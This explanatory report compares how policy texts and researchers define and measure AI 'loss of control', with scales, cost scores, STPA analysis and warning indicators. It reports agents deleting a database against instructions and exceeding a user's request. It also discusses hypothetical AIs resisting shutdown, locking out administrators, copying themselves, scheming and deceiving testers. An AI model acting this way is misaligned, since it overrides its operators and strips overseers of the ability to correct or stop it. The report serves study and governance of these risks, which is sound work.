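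The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, has no such condition. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, which covers the most advanced models, applies the term to any risk that people will become unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". These risks may come from sources such as misalignment, deception, self-replication or power-seeking. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

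Two American texts date from the same day, 29 September 2025. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025), which became law that day, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. In the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) went to a Senate committee after Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it. Their bill defines a loss-of-control scenario in seven alternative ways. An AI system meets the definition if it

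- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming,
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set,
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation,
- operates beyond the scope they intended,
- pursues goals other than theirs,
- undermines people's means of overseeing it or shutting it down, or
- "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that is "harmful to humanity".

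Stix and colleagues pointed out that the 2025 safety report left it unclear whether a loss of control would count if people could reverse it only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 edition includes losses that people could reverse only at extreme cost, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts that edition's definition.

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, published a brief about AI agents that had breached the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the agents. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition is much closer to the EU's wording than to the safety report's, although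 Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also led the work on the safety reports.

AI companies have mostly approached loss of control through the abilities of their models. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind committed in its 2025 safety framework to assessing abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". They also note that OpenAI discussed loss of control among the societal effects in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A company can test for such abilities before anything goes wrong, but it can't determine from a list of abilities when control has been lost.

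| Text | How capable must the system be? | What do people lose? | Must the loss last? | Must harm follow? | Does human intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan, 2024 | Able to defeat every attempt to contain it | Control | In effect, yes | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Safety report, 2025 | General-purpose | Control by anyone | No clear way back | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Advanced, "such as AGI" | Control | No clear way back | Not specified | Not mentioned |
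| EU code, 2025 | Among the most advanced general-purpose models | Control | No | Not in the definition | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Undefined | Not specified | Yes, death or bodily injury | Not mentioned |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No minimum in the definition | Control, oversight or simple obedience | No | Only in the last alternative | Not mentioned |
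| Safety report, 2026 | General-purpose | Control by anyone | Recovery is impossible or extremely costly | No | No |
| UN panel's brief, 2026 | Autonomous | Control | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |

### Where the definitions disagree

None of these texts limits loss of control to AGI, though the Singapore Consensus gives AGI as an example. Some of the researchers whom Stix and colleagues reviewed expect loss of control only from systems more intelligent than people, or from superintelligence. The EU code and California's law instead limit their scope by the computing power used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, but warned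 that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

Most of the texts refer to control rather than oversight. One exception is the emergency-preparedness report by Somani and colleagues at RAND, which defines loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to constrain an AI. California's law uses both. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes serious crimes that a model commits "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and separately includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. An unsupervised agent that attacks a hospital's computers but stops when told to could meet the first condition but not the second.

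The definitions differ most clearly on whether the loss must last. The safety reports and the Singapore Consensus require recovery to be at least very difficult, while the EU code treats difficulty of reversal as contributing to systemic risk but not essential to it. Other industries also use the phrase for temporary losses. Stix and colleagues found that in road safety it can mean a car turning away from the path its driver intended, which a good driver may correct within a second. They also found that the phrase's meaning varies too much, even within a single industry, for any of these uses to settle the question for AI.

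Definitions also differ on whether losing control is itself a harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the view that it is a psychological harm in itself with the more common view that it is a hazardous state, like driving with failed brakes, which may or may not lead to harm. California counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury.

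The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already accepted that even an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic. The 2025 edition compared such a loss of control to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. This weakens the reason *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* gives for preferring the 2026 wording, namely that it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks. An agent that kept copying itself and that nobody could eradicate would fit that wording even if it did little damage.

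The safety reports' definition applies whether or not anyone intended the loss of control. The 2025 report describes how one motivated person might deliberately give up control of a sufficiently capable system by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. The report found little research on safeguards against this and little evidence about how many people would try it. By contrast, the definition that Stix and colleagues quote from Somani and colleagues refers to "unintended" consequences, so a deliberate release fits it less easily.

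*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides cases by the AI's intent. It calls a loss "adversarial" if an AI system tries to undermine human control, and "accidental" if the loss comes from overdependence or from many systems interacting too quickly for people to intervene. A misaligned agent that evades its operators is therefore "adversarial", although many researchers would call the event an accident because no person wanted it. The distinction helps in choosing a response. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, may be enough to stop interacting systems. An agent that adapts to each countermeasure may require a planned series of increasingly drastic ones.

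### The case of the deleted database

Stix and colleagues applied the definitions in the EU code and the 2025 safety report to a real event, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. People easily regained control of the agent. Stix and colleagues conclude that the EU's definition can cover this event, because people could not reliably direct the system, but that the safety report's cannot.

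The 2026 report's wording doesn't cover it either. Restoring the data might have been very expensive, but the definition concerns the cost of regaining control of the AI, which was low here. The Gladstone plan and the Singapore Consensus exclude the case for similar reasons. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill clearly includes it, since the agent acted contrary to its instructions and broke its operators' rules. Each of the bill's first six alternatives makes sense without the phrase "harmful to humanity" in the seventh, although the word "otherwise" gives some support to reading that phrase as a limit on all of them.

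The EU and UN definitions both depend on how one reads the word "or". If people must lose both the ability to direct a system and the ability to stop it, the database case doesn't count as loss of control, because somebody stopped the agent. If losing either ability is enough, the case counts. Stix and colleagues apparently read the EU text the second way. The word "reliably" slightly supports their position, since stopping an agent once doesn't prove that one could always do so.

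Even on the broader reading, one deleted database probably isn't the kind of risk that the EU code covers. Under the code, companies should resolve doubts about its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The deletion might still be evidence that a model disobeys instructions, in which case the developer should consider it when assessing larger risks.

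Under California's law, the deletion isn't a loss-of-control incident if nobody was hurt. To count separately as a catastrophic risk, it would have to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The model must also have done one of the things the law lists, such as evading control.

Researchers sometimes use a broader definition than any of these laws, because they need to label thousands of test runs consistently. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses the state of the environment at time *t*, *s*ₜ, the agent's action, *a*ₜ, and the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state, A(*s*ₜ). An agent has escaped control if, at some time,

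*a*ₜ ∉ A(*s*ₜ) and Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≠ ∅

and nothing interrupts the change. Here Δ is the change that an outside observer could see. Deleting the database was not an authorised action, the records disappeared, and no safeguard intervened, so all the conditions hold. If a permission check had blocked the command, there would have been no loss of control, even if the agent had openly planned the deletion.

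This definition lets researchers work from logs without guessing at an agent's goals. But it leaves out how serious the effect was, so an agent that renamed one file without permission would count just as much as the one that deleted the database.

### Which definitions also cover misuse

The safety reports' definitions exclude misuse such as the earlier example of an extortionist who tells an AI agent to lock a utility's records until the utility pays. The agent obeys and would stop on command, so it is under somebody's control. The definitions would cover the case if the extortionist had released an agent that nobody could recall, provided the case also met the reports' conditions on regaining control.

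The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would probably also cover the obedient agent. It refers to "designers or operators", so an agent that follows its operator perfectly could still fall under the bill by breaking its designer's rules or exceeding the scope the designer intended. Any successful attempt to get around a model's safety training could therefore count as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly says that a chatbot circumventing a guardrail is "technically a loss of control event". An AI policy practitioner interviewed for that paper called the term "poorly defined to date".

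The EU and UN texts don't specify which humans must lose control. If the extortionist uses the developer's own service, the developer can close the account, so the case doesn't fit their definitions well. If the extortionist has stolen the model and runs it on private servers, the developer can no longer direct it or shut it down, though the extortionist can. This would be a loss of control if "humans" means the developer, but not if it means people in general.

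| Text | Agent deletes a database and people stop it | Agent obeys an extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan | Not covered | Not covered while people can contain it |
| Safety reports, 2025 and 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Singapore Consensus | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU code | Covered by a broad reading | Perhaps, if the developer can't stop it |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered unless someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic | Not clearly loss of control, but possibly a catastrophic risk |
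| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Covered | Probably covered |
| UN panel's brief | Covered by a broad reading | Perhaps, if the developer can't stop it |
| *The Missing Boundary* | Covered | Depends on who counts as the operator |

In the last row, if the extortionist runs the agent, everything it does is authorised. But if the extortionist hijacks the utility's agent, locking the records breaks the utility's rules, so the definition applies even though a person ordered the attack.

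The U.S. Congress bill's definition of loss of control overlaps with misuse, though this may do little harm. The bill lists loss-of-control scenarios among "adverse AI incidents", alongside weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists and threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Energy would evaluate how likely such incidents are, and the list doesn't require it to put each event under only one heading. But a count of loss-of-control incidents based on this definition would also include ordinary crimes, so it wouldn't show how often AI systems escape *everyone's* control.

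### The cost of a broad or narrow definition

A broad definition brings problems to officials' attention while people can still correct them, but it also covers many events that don't matter. Suppose a company's agents complete ten million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 breaks an instruction in a way that affects something outside the agent. If the company had to report each case, it would send a hundred reports a day. Officials might start to skim them and miss the one about an agent copying itself to another company's servers.

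Stix and colleagues warn that such "crying wolf" could also make people sceptical of loss of control in general. Someone who has heard "loss of control" applied to a chatbot that swore at a customer may not take the term seriously when a system resists shutdown.

A narrow definition avoids this, but officials may be unable to apply it in time. Nobody can be sure that there is "no clear path to regaining control" until they have tried the available paths, and by then a warning is of little use. The phrase "extremely costly" in the 2026 definition allows an earlier response, but the definition sets no figure, and someone still has to estimate the cost during the crisis. The 2025 safety report warned that if AI progress were extremely rapid and systems often hid their misalignment, waiting for clear evidence of danger might not leave enough time to develop safeguards and the capacity to govern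 these systems.

The safety reports' definition suits their purpose, which is to describe a severe risk to policymakers. Counting every coding agent that disobeyed an instruction would serve that purpose badly. Problems arise if legislators copy the definition into a reporting law, or if journalists use a reporting category as evidence that the severe scenario has begun. Stix and colleagues proposed a graded scale partly so that a single definition would not have to serve for both describing severe risk and reporting incidents.

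The EU and California partly avoid the choice by imposing different duties before and after an incident. Throughout a model's life, companies that sign the EU code must assess the risk of losing control of it. Whether they must report an incident depends mainly on the harm it caused. A definition that would produce constant false alarms if it triggered reports causes fewer problems when it only tells companies what to assess.

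### Duties and liability

The EU code treats misuse and loss of control as separate risks, but a company must handle both the same way, by identifying each risk, analysing it, deciding whether it is acceptable, and reducing it if it isn't. The code describes the risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly by how much a model helps "malicious actors". For loss of control, it lists causes within the model, such as deception and resistance to having its goals changed. Testers must be as skilled as the relevant misusers at getting dangerous behaviour out of a model, and must minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test.

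The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The deleted database might fall under the fifteen-day rule if the damage was serious enough.

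Under the code, the company can send this report before deciding whether the incident was misuse or loss of control. A root-cause analysis can follow later, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also uses a single term, "(self-)exfiltration", for a thief taking a model's weights and a model moving its own. That seems sensible, since investigators may need weeks to find out which happened.

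The two-day rule has an odd gap, however. If an AI system took over a power grid for a week and engineers then recovered it completely, the disruption would be serious but perhaps not "irreversible". The company would still have to report any serious breach, death or other listed harm, but it might have more than two days to do so. Near misses matter mostly as supporting data in reports about actual serious incidents.

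In California, whether an incident counts as loss of control or misuse can decide whether the developer has to report it. If a model that is out of control injures one person, its developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The developer generally doesn't have to report a criminal's use of the same model to injure ten people, because harm from misuse normally counts only when it reaches the catastrophic threshold. If the misuse involves stolen or tampered weights, however, one injury is enough. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting a small incident would therefore have a reason to call it misuse, and officials couldn't cite a definition in the law to dispute that, because the law doesn't define loss of control.

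For incidents the law covers, the reporting deadlines don't depend on the cause. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California also requires developers to report early signs of loss of control, even if no one is injured. The rule covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law has no equivalent rule for a criminal's attempt that the developer blocks. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and their published safety frameworks must address models that circumvent oversight during that use. The law excludes risks from information that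 is already public in a similar form, which mainly narrows the duties concerning misuse.

These texts do not settle who should compensate the victims. California's law penalizes large developers that fail to publish or report what it requires, make false statements, or break their own safety frameworks. The penalties apply equally to misuse and loss of control. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for these developers, because the law 's "large" category covers only those earning more than $500 million a year. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In misuse cases, prosecutors can also look for the person who gave the order, but when no person directed the harm, they can look only to those who built, deployed or supervised the system.

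By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Loss of control" is not among the terms it must review.

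## Measuring degrees of loss and analysing control itself, 2025 and 2026

A law has to define what counts as loss of control, but researchers can measure it by degree. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, published a scale that runs from one agent's disobedience to human extinction. Other researchers asked the more basic question of what control is. Their answers expose a weakness in the scale, which measures how much damage an AI does and only indirectly whether anyone can stop it.

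### Twelve scenarios with a price

Stix and colleagues searched 130 academic papers, think-tank reports and government documents for passages that explained in detail how an AI could bring about some outcome, either as a story or as a close argument. They kept the 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these described the outcome precisely enough for someone to estimate its cost.

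Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two others in engineered pandemics and another two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a war, a cybercrime, an economic collapse and the slow manipulation of people who use an email assistant.

Both infrastructure scenarios come from a 2025 article by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. In one, American utilities hand much of the electricity grid to AI systems that turn out to have the wrong target. The systems black out customers to balance the grid, people buy batteries, which increase demand, and the systems then throttle battery production. In the other, a security program spreads through banks, hospitals and transport, treats human delays as a risk and locks the administrators out. When people try to take it offline, it survives in firmware and backups.

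Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of the blackouts by assuming that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU would go unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The midpoint of their estimate is $2.26 trillion. For the security program, they assumed damage across the whole United States as severe as Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria caused in the places it hit, which gives a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion.

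They sorted the possible outcomes into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can easily contain it.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as extinction would be.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation. Real events up to that time fell in the lowest group, deviations. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, though they think some could be early warnings of it.

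### The formula and what it leaves out

The scale has two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI and stopping whatever process the AI has started. Repairing the damage afterwards doesn't count. Stix and colleagues compare this to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones up again. They use economic cost to stand for both axes and convert it to a score:

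score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion, slightly more than their estimate of the cost of extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this to $1.4 billion for inflation. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is 9.146 and that of 550 trillion is 14.740, so the boundary lies at 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62.

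| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Boundary between deviation and bounded loss* | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Grid software causes long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI sets off a conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
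| A security program locks out administrators | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down a web of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

A logarithmic scale is useful here because large errors in the estimates change the score only slightly. The highest estimate for the security program is about 20 times the lowest, yet the score rises only from 82 to 91. But the scale also gives similar scores to very different catastrophes. The lethal virus, which would kill 25% to 35% of humanity under the paper's assumptions, scores only about four points below extinction. That gap is smaller than the one between a $1 billion accident and a $10 billion accident.

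A more serious problem is that each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes, so every point lies on the diagonal and the chart holds no more information than a single line would. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the figure because the scenarios rarely include enough detail to estimate a separate one for persistence, and they suggest research on cases where the two values differ.

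For anyone who wants to know whether people can regain control, the formula can rank incidents in the wrong order. Suppose an agent copies itself across the internet, nobody can remove it, and it does $50 million of damage. It scores 52, which the formula classes as a deviation. Now suppose a faulty agent blacks out a country for six hours at a cost of $10 billion, and engineers then switch it off for good. This incident scores 68, which the formula classes as a bounded loss.

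The email assistant has the same problem. In the original story, by Critch and Russell, it makes people's messages more cynical until many people distrust one another. Stix and colleagues assumed that this would give another 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, an anxiety disorder, with medical costs of $2,305 each per year. The total exceeds $1.4 billion, so the case counts as bounded loss of control. Yet the company could presumably have withdrawn the assistant at any time. People were slow to notice the harm, which is a failure of oversight.

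Critch and Russell's production web has two versions. In one, people manage to shut the companies down, which is a bounded loss, and in the other, people die before they can do so, which is a strict loss. Until the last moment, people have lost the same amount of control in both versions, and the endings differ in whether people agree to act in time.

The $1.4 billion boundary is also rather high for infrastructure. The 2011 assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure for everything. An AI that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore count as a deviation on their scale, although the 2011 assessment would class the same damage by a hacker as a national-level event.

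They also inferred that "loss of control" doesn't cover small events, because the bottom of their chart was empty. This inference is weak. People who write scenarios about AI disasters have little reason to describe minor ones, so the chart is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of what the term means.

The largest omission is lasting disempowerment without extinction. Stix and colleagues left it out because its outcome is too uncertain to put a dollar cost on, and they list it as a question for later research. They did include Carlsmith's scenario, in which humanity permanently loses power, but they assigned it the cost of extinction, which Carlsmith had mentioned as one likely route. The slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no similar outcome whose cost could be used instead. If the economy grew while people lost their influence over it, the dollar cost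 might be zero or even negative, and the formula would not reflect the loss.

### Living beside a powder keg

The rest of the Apollo work doesn't depend on the formula. Stix and colleagues found that researchers disagree about which abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, how those abilities break down into smaller ones, and at what level they become dangerous. A manager can't wait for them to agree before installing an agent, but can limit the agent's deployment context, affordances and permissions.

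Their worked example is an assistant that manages somebody's email. They would remove its internet access, which it doesn't need to answer messages. It can archive messages instead of deleting them, and see when its user is busy without seeing why. The same reasoning applies at a waterworks, where an agent that forecasts demand needs meter readings but not a connection to the valves. They would refuse to deploy AI for a few uses, such as the direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

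They doubt that such restraint will last. In the state of vulnerability that would follow, they think something is very likely to trigger a loss of control eventually, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. They conclude that every deployment carries some risk.

Whether a disastrous fault is bound to happen eventually depends on how the odds change over time. If the chance stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one such fault in a century is 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having one stays below 2%. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so they can't rule out that the odds fall this way. But they give a reason to doubt it, because they argue that every new model, permission or use changes the risk and may undo what engineers have learned. They recommend assuming that a fault is coming and using thorough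 testing, constant monitoring and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly to keep it from spreading.

### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues think most people in this discussion ask whether they can restrain an AI before asking what they want control for, and that this is the wrong place to start. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This excludes foregone conclusions, such as the sunrise, and lucky outcomes, such as winning the lottery.

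An "entity" is whoever sets the goals, which may be a person, a company or a field of research. An AI can also be an entity if it behaves as though it has goals. A "system" is the means of achieving the goals. The two can overlap, as when a teacher sets a goal for a class and is also part of the means of reaching it.

Chin and colleagues express this as a function f(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal if it has at least one system available for which the function returns "yes". For example, a water utility might be in control of keeping its water clean but not of maintaining water pressure on a hot afternoon.

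They then set out four requirements for being in control. A water utility operator responsible for supplying a town with safe water would need to meet all four.

The operator must first be able to set goals and change them. In a normal week, the goals are full tanks and the right amount of chlorine. If a main bursts, the operator may have to supply the hospital first and tell everyone else to boil their water. An outage could remove this ability completely by cutting the operator off from everyone who can authorise the change. An overconfident AI forecast could partly damage it by leading the utility to promise more water than it can pump. Or the utility may have bought an expensive AI system that minimises electricity use and can't be redirected during a fire.

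Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Meters measure the pressure and the chlorine level, the operator decides what to do, pumps and valves carry out the decision, and the meters show the result. Sensing fails if a meter sticks, much as ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 before it crashed. Acting fails if a valve jams or opens an hour too late. Decisions can fail even when every reading is correct, because a good regulator needs an accurate model of what it regulates, as Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970. An operator who approves whatever an AI recommends may gradually lose that model.

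Control also requires what Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough different responses, strong and fast enough to deal with whatever happens. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. If the pumps can deliver 100 litres a second but the software caps them at 60 to save energy, the fire brigade gets 60. Timing also matters, since a weekly water test will usually miss contamination that lasts a day.

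Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole, though they needn't be identical. It doesn't matter to a delivery company that a driver also wants to learn the guitar. But if one agent at the utility lets the tanks run low every evening to wait for cheap electricity, and a manager has promised the fire brigade full tanks, their goals conflict over how full the tanks should be.

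These requirements can conflict. A rule that forbids the agent to close any main valve stops it from cutting off the hospital's water, but also from isolating a burst pipe. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and variety. The narrow permissions that Stix and colleagues recommend have this drawback, so a utility might have good reason to loosen them.

### Losing control to nobody

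On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose the utility's repair crew can check 20 leak reports a day and normally receives ten, all of them real. Then a badly designed app starts generating 190 false reports a day that look just like the real ones. The crew can now check only a tenth of the 200 reports, so on an average day it finds one real leak and misses nine. The utility has lost control of its leaks, even though the app has no goal concerning water and no access to the valves. Chin and colleagues mention the same problem in courts that receive floods of AI-generated fake evidence and journals that receive fake submissions.

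Automation can also reduce people's ability to respond even when no AI has taken over, as in the imagined blackout where utilities had cut their control-room staff.

People may then make matters worse by trying too hard to get control back. In an example from Chin and colleagues, an AI system that monitors a border becomes unreliable, and the government sends in an army while engineers repair it. The neighbouring country mistakes this for an attack, and the two countries go to war, although a technician could have fixed the original fault.

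How much people have lost depends on the goal in question. The crew of the Titanic lost control of the ship, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers might still have reached New York. A utility that loses its pumps may also still keep people alive with water tankers. Planners can prepare such backups even if they can't improve the AI, since tankers help no matter why the pumps stopped.

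However, this definition of "loss of control" also covers many failures that have nothing to do with AI, since a drought or an ordinary burst pipe can stop a utility from achieving its goals. Chin and colleagues accept this and say that such losses have existed for a long time. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system can no longer be brought back under control would still need a narrower term.

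A second difficulty is that people can nominally regain control by lowering their goals. A utility that can no longer supply water all day might aim to supply it for two hours a day, and reliably succeed. Chin and colleagues can answer that it has still lost control of the higher goal of keeping the town healthy, but this answer works only as long as the highest goals stay fixed. If people gradually came to accept a life in which machines decide everything important, and wanted nothing else, there would be little reason under the definition to say that they had lost control.

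### Whether people had control, and whether they should want it

Some critics reject the idea of losing control. According to Chin and colleagues, Lee argued in 2021 that people never had control and so can't lose it, and Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that outsiders can disturb a political or social system but never command it. Watson and Brezovec are also reported to call control a collapsing fantasy.

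This is partly right, and Chin and colleagues agree that nobody has absolute control. But a shepherd with a good dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. A town that had safe water on 364 days last year and 200 days this year has lost something, whether or not its control was ever complete. Lee's objection seems strong against the idea that humanity used to steer history, but weak against a claim that people can no longer achieve a particular goal they used to achieve.

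The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned in 2022 whether control is always good. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, Nyholm thinks control has several dimensions: it can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery, so some kinds of control over AI might also be wrong. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable.

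Chin and colleagues largely avoid this dispute, because on their account people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI. They also say that having control of a goal doesn't imply that the goal is good. A dictator with an obedient AI would be in control. Nyholm's point therefore applies well beyond the treatment of machines, because a policy that preserves "human control" may leave the wrong people in control. The committee in *AI 2027* could have turned out to be such a group.

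### Control as an engineering problem

Safety engineers analyse such failures with methods that Nancy Leveson developed for systems where accidents can happen even though no part has broken. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an organisation and its machines as a set of controllers and the things they control. It defines safety by limits that the whole system must stay within, and control has failed if the system goes outside them. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for identifying in advance how that could happen. Barrett and colleagues adapted both to systems that contain AI.

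An analysis takes four steps. At a waterworks where an AI agent sets the chlorine dose, engineers would first name the losses they want to prevent, such as poisoned customers, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as too much chlorine in the pipes. They would then draw a diagram of who controls what and how each controller gets information about the system. Next, they would ask how each action a controller can take could be unsafe. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to the operator's power to suspend the agent and set the dose by hand.

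| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when it is needed | The operator leaves the agent running because the screen looks normal |
| The controller takes it when it isn't needed | The operator suspends a healthy agent after a false alarm and sets a worse dose |
| The controller takes it at the wrong time | The operator suspends the agent after the bad water has left the plant |
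| The controller keeps it up for the wrong length of time | The agent starts again before anyone has found the fault |

Barrett and colleagues expect the last two to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI may act much faster than the person in charge of it.

In the fourth step, the engineers look for reasons each unsafe action might happen. The operator may have the wrong instructions or a wrong idea of what the agent is doing, a sensor may mislead, or a command may not get through. Barrett and colleagues supply a table of causes specific to AI that engineers can use as prompts. One is that the agent has different goals from its designer and obeys a command to stop only if stopping doesn't interfere with those goals. Another is that regulation lags so far behind the technology that nobody has given the operator safe limits to enforce.

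STPA is good at finding accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose the agent adjusts the chlorine every minute, but the meter is so far down the pipe that each change takes 40 minutes to show up. When the reading is too low, the agent adds chlorine, and it keeps adding more because the reading hasn't changed yet. The meter is accurate and the agent follows its rule correctly, so an engineer who looks only for broken parts would find none. Moving the meter or slowing the agent down would fix the problem. Chin and colleagues would call this a failure of the control loop, but engineers using STPA work through the particular plant until they find it.

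Barrett and colleagues worked out the method only for a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI. They left out groups of interacting agents, AI systems that act as the controller, and people who deliberately sabotage control. The method doesn't solve alignment, and they didn't compare it with other methods or promise that it finds every hazard.

Whether STPA would work for an AGI is an open question. The paper offers an encouraging comparison with companies, where engineers have used STPA even though a chief executive controls an organisation that collectively knows and can do far more than any one person. But it adds that an AI may be faster than such an organisation and able to deceive on a larger scale. If engineers tried to draw a workable control structure for an AGI and couldn't, that would be a good reason not to build it.

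### Seven warning signs

An analysis of this kind happens before a system goes into service. Afterwards, somebody has to notice that control is slipping. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs they would expect to see before an attack and then watch for them. An *indicator* is a sign that would suggest trouble, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has occurred. Their report, for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators:

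- Scheming, where a system secretly pursues goals of its own while appearing aligned.
- Manipulation, where it exploits vulnerable users or its operators, or coordinates with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception, where it systematically gives people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- Self-preserving behaviour, where it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
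- Unauthorised resource acquisition, where it obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond what anyone has allowed it.
- Goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues a goal that looked right in training and is wrong in a new situation.
- Model and behaviour drift, where its alignment gradually degrades while it is in use.

The report combines these with warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has seen any of the indicators, and at Level 1 they have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products that people use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At Level 3 the incidents form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the means of control have failed, correction doesn't work, and the harm is large-scale.

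Unlike Apollo's scale, this lets a company raise the alarm before anyone has suffered a measurable economic loss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their definitions.

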